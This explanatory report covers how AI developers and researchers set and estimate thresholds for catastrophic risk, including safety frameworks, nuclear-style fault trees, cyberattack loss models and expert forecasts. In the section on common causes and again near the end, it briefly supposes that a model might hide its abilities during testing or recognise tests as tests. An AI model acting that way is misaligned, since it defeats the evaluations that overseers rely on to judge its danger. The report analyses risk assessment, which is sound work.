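| Up to five times the cost of human researchers | Anthropic | Ability to replace its research staff |
| Twice the baseline rate of AI progress | Anthropic | Speed of progress |
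| Four times the effective compute, or six months of improvements | Anthropic, 2025 version | When to consider a full new assessment |

Even a precise number can be hard to apply. Anthropic takes twice the rate of progress to mean two years of progress in one. If a combined measure of computing power and algorithmic efficiency normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the rate means it grows 81-fold, not 18-fold.

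Developers also set limits on test scores. OpenAI, for example, decides in advance which test scores would indicate that a model may have reached a new tier. Other tests measure how often safeguards fail, but a limit on that failure rate does not by itself limit the risk of a catastrophe. For example, a rule might allow a model to answer at most 5% of dangerous requests in a benchmark. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who tries 20 phrasings of a request has about a 64% chance of getting an answer (1 − 0.95²⁰). The annual probability of a catastrophe also depends on how many people try and whether the answer is enough for them to succeed, so the same 5% failure rate could be consistent with an annual risk of one in a million or one in a hundred.

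### Deriving a capability threshold from a risk threshold

A developer could connect the two kinds of threshold with a risk model. Say it accepts an added risk of 10⁻⁴ a year from biological attacks that kill at least 1,000 people. It estimates that two groups of novices attempt such an attack each year, and that 1% of groups complete a difficult laboratory step without AI. A group that completes the step goes on to cause a catastrophe with probability 10⁻³. If a fraction x of groups complete the step with the model's help, the added risk is within the limit when

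2 × 10⁻³ × (x − 0.01) ≤ 10⁻⁴

which gives x ≤ 0.06. The capability threshold is therefore a model that enables 6% of novices to complete the step, which the developer could test in a laboratory trial. If a new model raises the figure to 31%, the added risk is 6×10⁻⁴ a year, and safeguards must remove at least five-sixths of it.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of pairing. In its terms, the trial result would be a key risk indicator, and a measure of how well the safeguards work would be a key control indicator. When the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own.

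The derived threshold is only as accurate as the risk model. If 20 groups try each year instead of two, the threshold falls from 6% to 1.5%. A trial would need thousands of participants in each arm to distinguish a 1.5% success rate from the 1% rate without AI.

None of the five developers appears to have published such a derivation. In the 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic says it chose capabilities based on commissioned research, discussions with experts and forecasters, and its own deliberations. These are reasonable ways to identify dangerous abilities, but they don't show that the risk just below a threshold is acceptable. OpenAI says it estimates probabilities of harm, which are one of the inputs to such a derivation, but its framework doesn't show how those estimates determine the tiers.

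### How independent researchers scored the frameworks

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and who oversees the process. The researchers published a score for each company on each criterion, 780 in all, with supporting quotations and reasons.

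Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%.

One criterion in the assessment is whether a company defines its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it will accept, in terms of probability and severity. All twelve companies scored below 25% on this criterion. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company without an explicit tolerance still sets one implicitly through its choice of safeguards, which outsiders have difficulty examining.

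A company that adopted all of its competitors' best practices would still score only 39% in risk analysis and evaluation, which includes risk tolerance, compared with 75% in risk governance. Companies can copy banks by setting up audit committees, but they have no established method for calculating the risk of an AI catastrophe.

The scores measure what companies have written down, and a company may be more or less careful in practice. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement. They based their criteria on an earlier framework that one of them, Siméon Campos, helped write, so the scores partly reflect SaferAI's view of good risk management. That matters less for the finding on risk tolerance, because Collman and colleagues independently reached the same conclusion about five of the leading developers.

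### Anthropic ends its implied commitment to pause

In 2025, Anthropic still described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". This implied it would pause if it could not keep them there. The third version of the policy, released in February 2026, dropped that language.

The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, Anthropic will keep its existing protections against biological and chemical misuse. But security strong enough to stop governments from stealing a model, previously a requirement for some future models, is now only a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic still commits to delaying development as needed if it has a clear lead in building a model that crosses the research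 threshold, or if all competitors with such models have shown that they can contain the risk and Anthropic has not yet matched them.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change besides the collective-action problem. Its thresholds had turned out to be more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The company also said that the political climate was hostile to regulation and that no company could meet certain security standards alone. It quoted a report in which the research organisation RAND called the highest of these standards "currently not possible".

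Another reason, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, was that the old rules gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. Crossing one could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

In place of the old commitment, Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months. It must assess the absolute risk that remains from each threat after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify the overall risk. It must report on marginal risk only if the industry's absolute risk is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by comparison with other developers. It must then describe how its models and safeguards compare with theirs, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Anthropic says that these reports "quantify risk", but its policy does not require a number, and the headings of its *Risk Report*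 (2026) use phrases such as "very unlikely".

Williams and Freund, writing in a personal capacity for the research organisation GovAI, were at first rather negative, worrying that Anthropic had become more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They argued that a pause would have been a credible warning to governments, while a report in which a company admits high risk but still justifies deployment would attract less attention. They also worried that other companies might weaken their own commitments without matching Anthropic's new transparency. Anthropic also sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

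Williams and Freund became more positive after studying the change. The old commitment had always been conditional, since a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protections. Keeping the commitment and using this exception would have encouraged the company to claim that its marginal risk was small. They preferred an honest change to a promise that Anthropic would not keep, and valued the reports' coverage of models used only inside the company. But they thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum spending on safety, and that it should push harder for regulation if it believes competition is the main obstacle.

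Anthropic's actions in November 2026 partly addressed these criticisms. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it had also postponed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay, and called for laws that would let regulators block training or release when the risk is unacceptable. So Anthropic was willing to slow down without a binding commitment. But it chose both the timing and the standard for resuming, and competitors or investors could lead it to choose differently next time.

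### Should developers publish the risk they accept?

In a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, Collman and colleagues call for developers to publish an estimate of the total risk they are creating, including risks nobody has identified yet. They also want to know how reliable the safeguards are, how often tests wrongly clear a model, how much residual risk the company accepts and how it arrived at each figure. They believe that building superintelligence with current knowledge would most likely end in disaster, but their demand does not depend on that belief. A developer who thinks the risk is tiny should find it easier to publish a number than one who thinks it is large.

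One reply is that any such number would be falsely precise. Anthropic gave a similar reason in 2024 for dropping the sixfold buffer that its first policy had required between the models it tested and a dangerous capability level. It said the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be.

Collman and colleagues answer that engineers should quantify their uncertainty even when the figure is a guess, and revise it as they learn more. A wide range would avoid false precision. If a developer put its annual risk between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻², readers would learn that it could not rule out a 1% chance of catastrophe, which they would not learn if it only called the risk "low".

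The other objection, that developers would publish estimates that are too low, is harder to answer. Collman and colleagues argue that an honest figure could discourage investors and lead policymakers to question whether these companies should exist. The same pressure would affect any figure a company published. Collman and colleagues welcome critics disputing the numbers, but critics can do this well only if they can see the evidence. METR had access to extensive unpublished data when it reviewed Anthropic's research risks, and a reviewer with similar access could check the assumptions behind a probability.

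Developers could also publish their risk tolerance before they trust their estimates enough to enforce it. If Anthropic had defined "acceptable" risk in 2025 as, say, a 10⁻⁴ chance of a catastrophic incident per year, anyone could have checked whether the 2026 version allowed more.

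## Can the probability be calculated from a model of how the harm would happen?

A developer that published how much risk it accepts would still need a risk estimate to compare with that figure. It could produce one with probabilistic risk assessment, the step-by-step method that nuclear engineers have used since the 1970s. Ziosi and colleagues found in 2026 that AI developers and researchers still use such established methods comparatively little.

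### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches wherever events could take a different course. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each branch and adds up the branches that end in disaster. A fault tree runs in the opposite direction, from a failure back to its causes, which meet at gates. At an AND gate, all the causes must occur together. At an OR gate, any one of them is enough. For two independent causes with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the formulas are

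AND: p₁ × p₂

OR: 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

Engineers usually combine fault trees with event trees. EDF Energy's *Level 1 PSA*, part of the safety analysis for the British version of the EPR reactor, uses fault trees to find the chance that a safety system fails when needed, then puts those figures into event trees to calculate the core damage frequency.

Imagine a reactor that loses its outside electricity supply once every 20 years. It has two diesel generators, each with a 2% chance of failing to start. The fault tree for "no backup power" joins them with an AND gate, which gives 0.02 × 0.02 = 4×10⁻⁴. If both fail, operators have a 10% chance of not restoring power before the core overheats. The frequency of core damage along this branch is

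0.05 × 4×10⁻⁴ × 0.1 = 2×10⁻⁶ per year

A full assessment adds up many such branches. Most of the inputs can be measured. For example, operators regularly start their diesel generators and record any failures.

### What changes when the system is an AI model

Engineers can't apply this method to AI unchanged, as Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. An analyst can model a power grid as generators, transformers and circuit breakers, look up how often each one fails, and combine the rates. A neural network has no separate parts with known failure rates. Developers also keep retraining it, and a capable system might find ways to cause harm that the analyst didn't include. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while it runs.

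Their version keeps the trees but changes how assessors fill them in. Assessors work through a list of the system's capabilities, specialist knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could harm. For each item, they consider what would become possible if that item alone were as strong as it plausibly could be. They then trace pathways forwards from an ability, as in an event tree, and backwards from a harm, as in a fault tree. One forward pathway runs from advanced reasoning, through the exploitation of a security flaw, to the disruption of critical infrastructure. They place each scenario's probability in a broad band, such as an order of magnitude, rather than giving a precise figure.

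Wisakanto and colleagues chose breadth over precision, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question". This is a sensible way to find neglected dangers, but wide probability bands are hard to compare with a limit. Suppose an assessor places twenty scenarios in the band from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ a year. Their total is between 2×10⁻⁵ and 2×10⁻⁴ a year, so the assessor can't tell whether the system meets a limit of 10⁻⁴.

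### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

Researchers at SaferAI and other organisations instead modelled a single field in depth. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of attack, from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model has the same basic formula:

expected annual loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per successful attack

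To estimate the chance of success, they split an attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods. It lists 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access and moving through the victim's network. An attack succeeds only if every tactic it needs succeeds, so the researchers multiply the probabilities, each conditional on success at the step before. Small improvements therefore compound. If an attack needed all 14 tactics and had a 90% chance at each, it would succeed 23% of the time. If AI raised each chance to 95%, it would succeed 49% of the time.

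The researchers first estimated the risk without useful AI from incident statistics, case studies and expert review. They then used two standard sets of test problems, or benchmarks: Cybench, which contains 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real software vulnerabilities. They ranked the problems by difficulty, selected five from each benchmark, and asked experts to suppose that a given problem was the hardest one an AI could solve. The experts then estimated each factor in the formula for attackers with that AI. Their answers form a curve relating test results to risk, so an analyst can estimate the risk from a new AI without consulting the experts again.

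Some of these links are weak. Phishing depends on social engineering, which means tricking people, but neither benchmark tests it. The curves also stop at the hardest problem, so they can't distinguish between two AI systems that both solve every problem.

Nine human experts supplied estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, which required about 50 estimates from each of them. For the AI-assisted versions of the other eight scenarios, the researchers prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five different security experts. Every estimate included a best guess and a range. A computer then picked one expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplied the values. Repeating this many times, a procedure called Monte Carlo simulation, produced a distribution of possible values for the expected annual loss.

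With AI at the level of October 2025, the expected loss rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for amateur phishing. It fell for espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues give two reasons for the fall. The simulated experts thought that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. They also gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than in the baseline, which lowered the average even where the best guess had hardly changed.

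The human and simulated experts could be compared only on the scenario that both had estimated. They agreed on probabilities to within 6% on average, but the simulated experts' figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiplied, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was larger, in some cases more than ten times as large.

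Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. Even accurate estimates of expected loss would be hard to compare with a limit on the probability of a catastrophe. An expected loss of $100 million a year could mean losing that amount every year or having a 1% chance each year of losing $10 billion. The spread of the results describes uncertainty about the average loss, not how losses vary from year to year, so a 10% chance that the *expected* annual loss exceeds $1 billion is different from a 10% chance of losing $1 billion next year. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer the probability of exceeding a given loss and recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

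### How one estimate can pass and fail the same limit

An invented example shows how a similar model could produce an annual probability. Suppose that two groups a year try to make a biological weapon with an AI model's help. Each has a 5% chance of producing a working agent. A group that succeeds has a one in a thousand chance of going on to kill at least 1,000 people. The annual probability of such an attack is

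2 × 0.05 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁴

All three inputs are uncertain. Suppose that each has a lognormal distribution, so its logarithm follows a bell curve and an estimate is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, and that each true value has a 90% chance of being within a factor of ten of its estimate. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the 90% range for the product extends a factor of 10 to the power √3, or about 54, above and below its estimate. The annual probability then has a 90% chance of being between about 1.9×10⁻⁶ and 5.4×10⁻³.

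The median of this distribution is 10⁻⁴, but the mean is much higher. A value 54 times too low reduces the average by less than 10⁻⁴, while a value 54 times too high adds far more. For a lognormal distribution,

mean = median × exp(σ²/2)

where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. Here σ is √3 × ln(10) ÷ 1.645, or about 2.42, so the mean is about 19 times the median. (A lognormal distribution allows the 5% chance to exceed 100% in about 1.6% of draws, which is impossible. Capping it at 100% lowers the mean to about 17 times the median.)

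If the limit is 10⁻³ a year, the result depends on which figure the regulator uses:

| Figure | Annual probability | Result against a limit of 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10⁻⁴ | Passes by a factor of ten |
| Mean | 1.9×10⁻³ | Fails |
| Upper end of the 90% range | 5.4×10⁻³ | Fails |

The mean is a better guide than the median to how many catastrophes to expect. For a thousand well-calibrated annual estimates like this one, multiplying by the median would predict 0.1 attacks, while the expected number would be about 1.9. But the mean depends heavily on the highest values, which experts know least about. In this example, the top 11% of values account for 89% of the mean. SaferAI's human experts produced a similarly lopsided distribution, with a mean above the 75th percentile.

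The mean can also change when the best guess doesn't. Suppose intelligence agencies confirm that two attempts a year is the best estimate, and narrow its range from a factor of ten to a factor of two. The median stays at 10⁻⁴, but the mean falls to about 7.8×10⁻⁴, so the model now passes. That is reasonable if the range narrowed because the agencies learned more about terrorists. However, a developer could get the same result by choosing overconfident experts who give narrow ranges.

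### Did the nuclear estimates prove accurate?

Nuclear power offers a test of such calculations because reactors have run long enough to have accidents. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the US Atomic Energy Commission first relied on a poll of experts, who put the chance of a very severe accident at around 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year. The commission admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure. By 1971, aerospace engineers had developed fault trees that could give better estimates. The commission also had a motive to use them, since its officials wanted to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely, according to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011).

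The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study*, published in 1975, put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. Its summary, reproduced in CCNR's *Rasmussen and the CANDU Reactor*, says that commercial reactors of the kind it considered had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. This record was weak support for the estimate, because even if the true rate had been a hundred times higher, there would still have been a 37% chance of no such accident in that time.

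In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979. Two months later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island. American reactors of this kind had run for perhaps 500 reactor-years by then, so the study's figure implied only about a 2.5% chance of a core melt in that time. But a rate calculated immediately after an accident overstates the risk, because the accident determines when the counting stops.

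The longer record is fairer to the study, though it depends on what one counts. Reactors have now run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years in the United States and 20,000 worldwide:

| What to count | Number | Observed rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| American accidents (Three Mile Island) | 1 | 2×10⁻⁴ |
| Accidents worldwide (adding Chernobyl and Fukushima) | 3 | 1.5×10⁻⁴ |
| Damaged reactors worldwide (three at Fukushima) | 5 | 2.5×10⁻⁴ |
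| The same, with partial melts at Fermi 1 in Michigan and twice at Saint-Laurent in France | 8 | 4×10⁻⁴ |

Defenders of the estimate can object to most of these entries. The study did not cover Chernobyl's Soviet design, and Fermi 1 and Saint-Laurent also used different technology. One tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima, so they were not independent events. Analysts also disagreed about how many reactor-years to count, and some included the US Navy's reactors, which add many reactor-years without a known core melt. Critics can reply that the operator at Fukushima still lost three reactors, and that a study should not get credit for missing the possibility that one event could destroy several.

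On any of these counts, the observed rate is three to eight times the study's estimate. This doesn't prove the estimate wrong. At 5×10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, 20,000 reactor-years would produce one accident on average, with about an 8% chance of three or more. The American record is even less surprising, with a 22% chance of at least one accident in 5,000 reactor-years. The study's figure was a median. If its uncertainty was a factor of five either way, the mean was about 8×10⁻⁵, which is closer to the observed rate.

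An error of less than a factor of ten is good for a first attempt at a new kind of calculation. But that calculation could draw on records of how often pumps, valves and generators failed. SaferAI's experts had no comparable data on how often attackers succeed with an AI at a given level, because nobody has collected any.

### Missing pathways, attackers who adapt and common causes

An analyst can add up only the pathways that someone has thought of. The NRC study did not clearly identify some accidents, although its summary has a heading on how its analysts knew they had included them all. A later study of five American plants lists failures that engineers came to understand better after 1975, such as leaking seals on the reactor's coolant pumps and hidden dependencies between systems. Engineers also discovered new ways to stop an accident once it had begun, so not all the omissions would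 have lowered the estimated risk. In the later study, the NRC advised caution about any core damage frequency below 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year because of the remaining uncertainties.

Statisticians can allow for unlisted causes by adding a "leak" term, an extra probability that the harm occurs in some other way. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, the companion paper to SaferAI's cyber models, sets this term to zero for simplicity, though it acknowledges that some pathways are missing. The missing probability can grow as the model is divided into finer steps. An expert who estimates whether a state's hackers will get into a network by any means can allow for methods nobody has listed, but once the analyst splits that estimate into named methods, it no longer covers the unlisted ones.

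SaferAI's models also don't work for entirely new kinds of attack, because they measure how much AI multiplies an existing risk. If nobody has ever carried out a kind of attack, the baseline is zero and so is any multiple of it. Murray and colleagues say that such threats need a different approach. Many of the catastrophes that a threshold is meant to prevent are of this kind.

Unlike equipment such as diesel generators, attackers also adapt to safeguards. Suppose hackers can choose between a method that works 10% of the time and one that works 8% of the time, and a new safeguard cuts the first method's success rate to 0.1%. A model that assumes they will keep using the first method predicts a hundredfold drop in successful attacks. If they switch to the second, the drop is only a fifth. Criminals do change their methods. Murray and colleagues mention that the ransomware group Cl0p used to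 both encrypt and steal its victims' data, but now increasingly only steals it.

Success can also attract more attackers. If AI doubles the chance that an attack succeeds, and twice as many people then try, the number of successful attacks quadruples. SaferAI's models estimate the number of attackers and their chance of success separately, without including this connection. They also leave out some things that would lower the risk, such as new defences and safeguards that stop attackers from using the AI.

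A shared cause can make several steps fail together. In the earlier reactor example, each of the two diesel generators has a 2% chance of failure. If one in twenty of those failures comes from something that disables both generators, such as a flood, the chance of losing both is 0.001 from the shared cause plus about 0.00036 from separate failures. The total is 3.4 times what it would be if the generators failed independently. At Fukushima, the earthquake cut the outside power supply and the tsunami flooded most of the backup generators.

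For AI, the most important common cause may be the testing itself. If testers fail to bring out a model's full abilities, or the model hides them, every estimate that relies on the test results will be too low. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* predicts that this possibility will outweigh any other single input once analysts include it. In the invented biological weapon example, suppose there is a 10% chance that the tests missed important abilities, and that if they did, both probabilities are five times higher. The annual risk would be 2.5×10⁻³ if the tests missed something, and the average over the two cases would be 3.4×10⁻⁴, more than three times the original estimate.

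Shared errors also widen the range. The factor of 54 applies if errors in the three inputs are independent. If one mistaken belief pushed all three in the same direction by the same proportion, the range would be a factor of 1,000 either way.

### The chance that the reasoning is wrong

The objection that Ord and colleagues raised about collider safety, that a calculated risk holds only if the reasoning behind it is sound, applies to AI as well. Suppose that an AI developer calculates an annual risk of 10⁻⁶. There is a 1% chance that its reasoning contains a serious flaw, and if it does, the risk is 10⁻³. By their formula, the total is

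10⁻⁶ × 0.99 + 10⁻³ × 0.01 ≈ 1.1×10⁻⁵

This is eleven times the developer's figure, and about 91% of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. More safeguards of the kind already in the calculation would barely help, because the total would still be 10⁻⁵ even if they reduced the calculated risk to zero.

A 1% chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1–1% of papers if every paper got as much scrutiny as those in top journals, and most flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff make dosing errors in 1–2% of drug administrations, even though a mistake can kill. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained mistakes, largely from rounding and copying.

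Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into three kinds. The calculation can contain a mistake, the model can leave out something important, or the underlying theory can be wrong. American scientists expected the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15. They understood the theory, but their model ignored the contribution of lithium-7, one of the materials in the bomb. The fallout irradiated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one of them died.

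A longer argument has more steps that could be wrong. One of the collider safety papers needed about 30 steps, and even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance of at least one error. The chance of error matters more when the calculated probability is tiny. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who worked on the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that a black hole would cause a disaster. Almost any doubt about the physics affects the estimated risk more than a figure that small.

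If the estimate is moderate, a flaw in the calculation could just as well mean that the risk is lower than calculated. But a risk calculated at 10⁻⁶ could be far higher and can be only slightly lower. For the same reason, allowing for a flaw hardly changes a high estimate. Someone who calculates a 10% risk and then allows for a 1% chance of a flaw will still end up near 10%.

A better reply is that the adjustment relies on a guess, because nobody can calculate how dangerous an AI model would be if the argument for its safety were wrong. If the risk in that case were 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻³, the total would be only 1.1×10⁻⁶, close to the developer's figure. Ord and colleagues agree that this is the hardest term to estimate, but they think a very low value needs its own justification. They also apply the argument to their own paper. Even a reader who thinks there is a 90% chance that they are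 wrong and the calculated 10⁻⁶ should stand would arrive at about 2×10⁻⁶ in this example, twice the developer's figure.

Using independent arguments, as Ord and colleagues recommend, can reduce the problem. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000, and the total risk in the example falls to 1.1×10⁻⁶. The collider's safety case used this approach. Physicists argued that any black holes would evaporate, that any that did not would probably keep an electric charge, and that dangerous neutral ones would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. Independence is harder to achieve in arguments about AI. A developer may argue that its model lacks dangerous abilities and also that it has no harmful goals, but both conclusions could depend on tests that the model had identified as tests.

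### Ranking risks without trusting the total

Murray and colleagues recommend their models for comparing risks and setting priorities, even though they distrust the totals. Nuclear history partly supports this use. According to the NRC, fault trees were good at exposing unexpected weaknesses, but they gave realistic odds of a meltdown only with enough data and with engineers imaginative enough to identify the important failures. The 1975 study found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk than the sudden break of a large pipe, which had been regulators' main concern. The accident at Three Mile Island fit this finding, and it did more for the method's reputation than any of the method's probabilities. It began with a minor fault and a valve that stuck open, and operators who misread the situation made it worse.

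Rankings can be more reliable than totals because some errors cancel. If an analyst overestimates two risks by a factor of ten each, their ratio is still correct. This works only when the errors are similar, and in SaferAI's models they may not be. Human experts made the AI-assisted estimates for one scenario, and a language model made them for the rest. The language model also estimated the experts' scenario, and some of its results differed from theirs by a factor of ten or more. Comparisons can also reflect the shape of the experts' ranges, as the apparent fall in risk from espionage shows. The models also did not identify one factor that researchers should study first, because all four contributed about equally to the uncertainty.

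Analysts can test parts of such a model. If it predicts a tenfold rise in ransomware losses and losses stay flat, something in it is wrong. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* proposes registering predictions in advance and comparing them with experiments and with data from security companies. It also describes a small check in which three of twelve probabilities were secretly changed before being sent to an expert reviewer, who objected to all three. This was encouraging, but one reviewer catching wrong numbers doesn't show that the others are right. A model that predicts ordinary ransomware well could also be badly wrong about attacks that kill thousands of people, because those would involve different attackers and targets.

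*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends using rough probabilities because some choices can't wait for better estimates. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to rely on. Decision-makers have to work with contested expert estimates when doing nothing is itself a choice. The US government already requires insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) proposes that it run the same exercise to estimate the costs of the most severe AI risks.

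Breaking the risk into steps also makes disagreements easier to resolve. Suppose one assessor puts the annual risk of a biological attack at 10⁻⁵ and another puts it at 10⁻³. If both publish their inputs, they may find that they agree completely about what the AI model can do, but that one expects an attempt every five years and the other expects twenty a year. Information from police and intelligence agencies might settle that dispute, but more tests of the model would not.

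## What do expert forecasts show?

An assessor can ask informed people to estimate a probability directly instead of calculating it step by step. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make better predictions, has done this for several kinds of AI catastrophe. It usually questions both specialists in the subject and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions, mostly on geopolitical and economic questions that were settled within a year or two.

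### The yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic

The institute's 2025 study of biological risk, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, is closest in form to an annual threshold. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. For each of 13 abilities that language models might gain, they then estimated the 2028 risk if tests showed that ability in early 2026. They also estimated the effect of safeguards.

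| Assumption | Median expert's probability for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (the baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, AI companies would keep their most capable models off public download sites and protect them against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals). Major economies would also require sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders.

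The baseline includes epidemics unrelated to AI. Subtracting it leaves 1.2 percentage points for a model that matches the virologists, 120 times a limit of 10⁻⁴ a year. Even with both safeguards, the influenza scenario adds 0.1 points, ten times that limit. These differences are only a rough guide to what AI would cause, because a forecaster may think a world in which AI passes the virology test by 2026 is more dangerous for other reasons too, such as faster progress in general.

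Most participants thought AI would not match the top virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then gave the test to virologists and to OpenAI's o3 model, and found that o3 already matched the best team in April 2025.

Some months after o3's result, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median estimate was again 0.3%, well below the 1.5% that the earlier conditional forecast implied for 2028, even though the new question was slightly broader and also counted outbreaks that cost $1 trillion. The participants may not have known about o3's score, or may have thought it mattered less than the earlier group had imagined. A regulator who had relied on the conditional forecast would have assumed five times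 the risk that this group estimated.

The same participants predicted the result of a laboratory trial by the nonprofit Active Site, which gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The median forecast was that 12% of those with only the internet would succeed, and 27% of those who also had language models. In fact, 6.6% of the internet-only group succeeded and 5.2% of the group with language models, or about five people and four people. With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a useful effect, and the models dated from mid-2025. After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk in 2028 and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

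*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches similar figures using a simple model based on historical cases and expert judgement. If AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and an operational study also showed significant results, the annual probability of a lone terrorist starting an epidemic might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. The report equates this increase to about 10,000 expected deaths a year, which implies that such an epidemic would kill roughly two million people on average.

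### The 2022 tournament

The institute's earlier work covered extinction. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts spent the summer and autumn of 2022 making forecasts and explaining them to one another. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports these medians:

| Event caused by AI | Deadline | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
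| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| | 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 survivors | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| | 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 about eight times higher than the superforecasters did. Tournament participants could earn money by persuading others, but few changed their minds, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other danger in the tournament.

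### Newer panels

The institute now surveys LEAP, a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's results from May and June 2026. Assuming that AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work by 2030, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the figures are 0.08%, 1% and 2%.

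The panel also considered a much smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The American state laws use a similar death toll but a damage threshold a hundred times lower. The median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by the end of 2050 and, if it happened at all, a 50% chance that it would happen by 2035. Multiplying the two gives about 31% by 2035, or just under 4% a year at a constant rate. That is nearly 200 times the British limit for accidents that kill 50 people, although that limit applies to one installation and the forecast covers the whole world.

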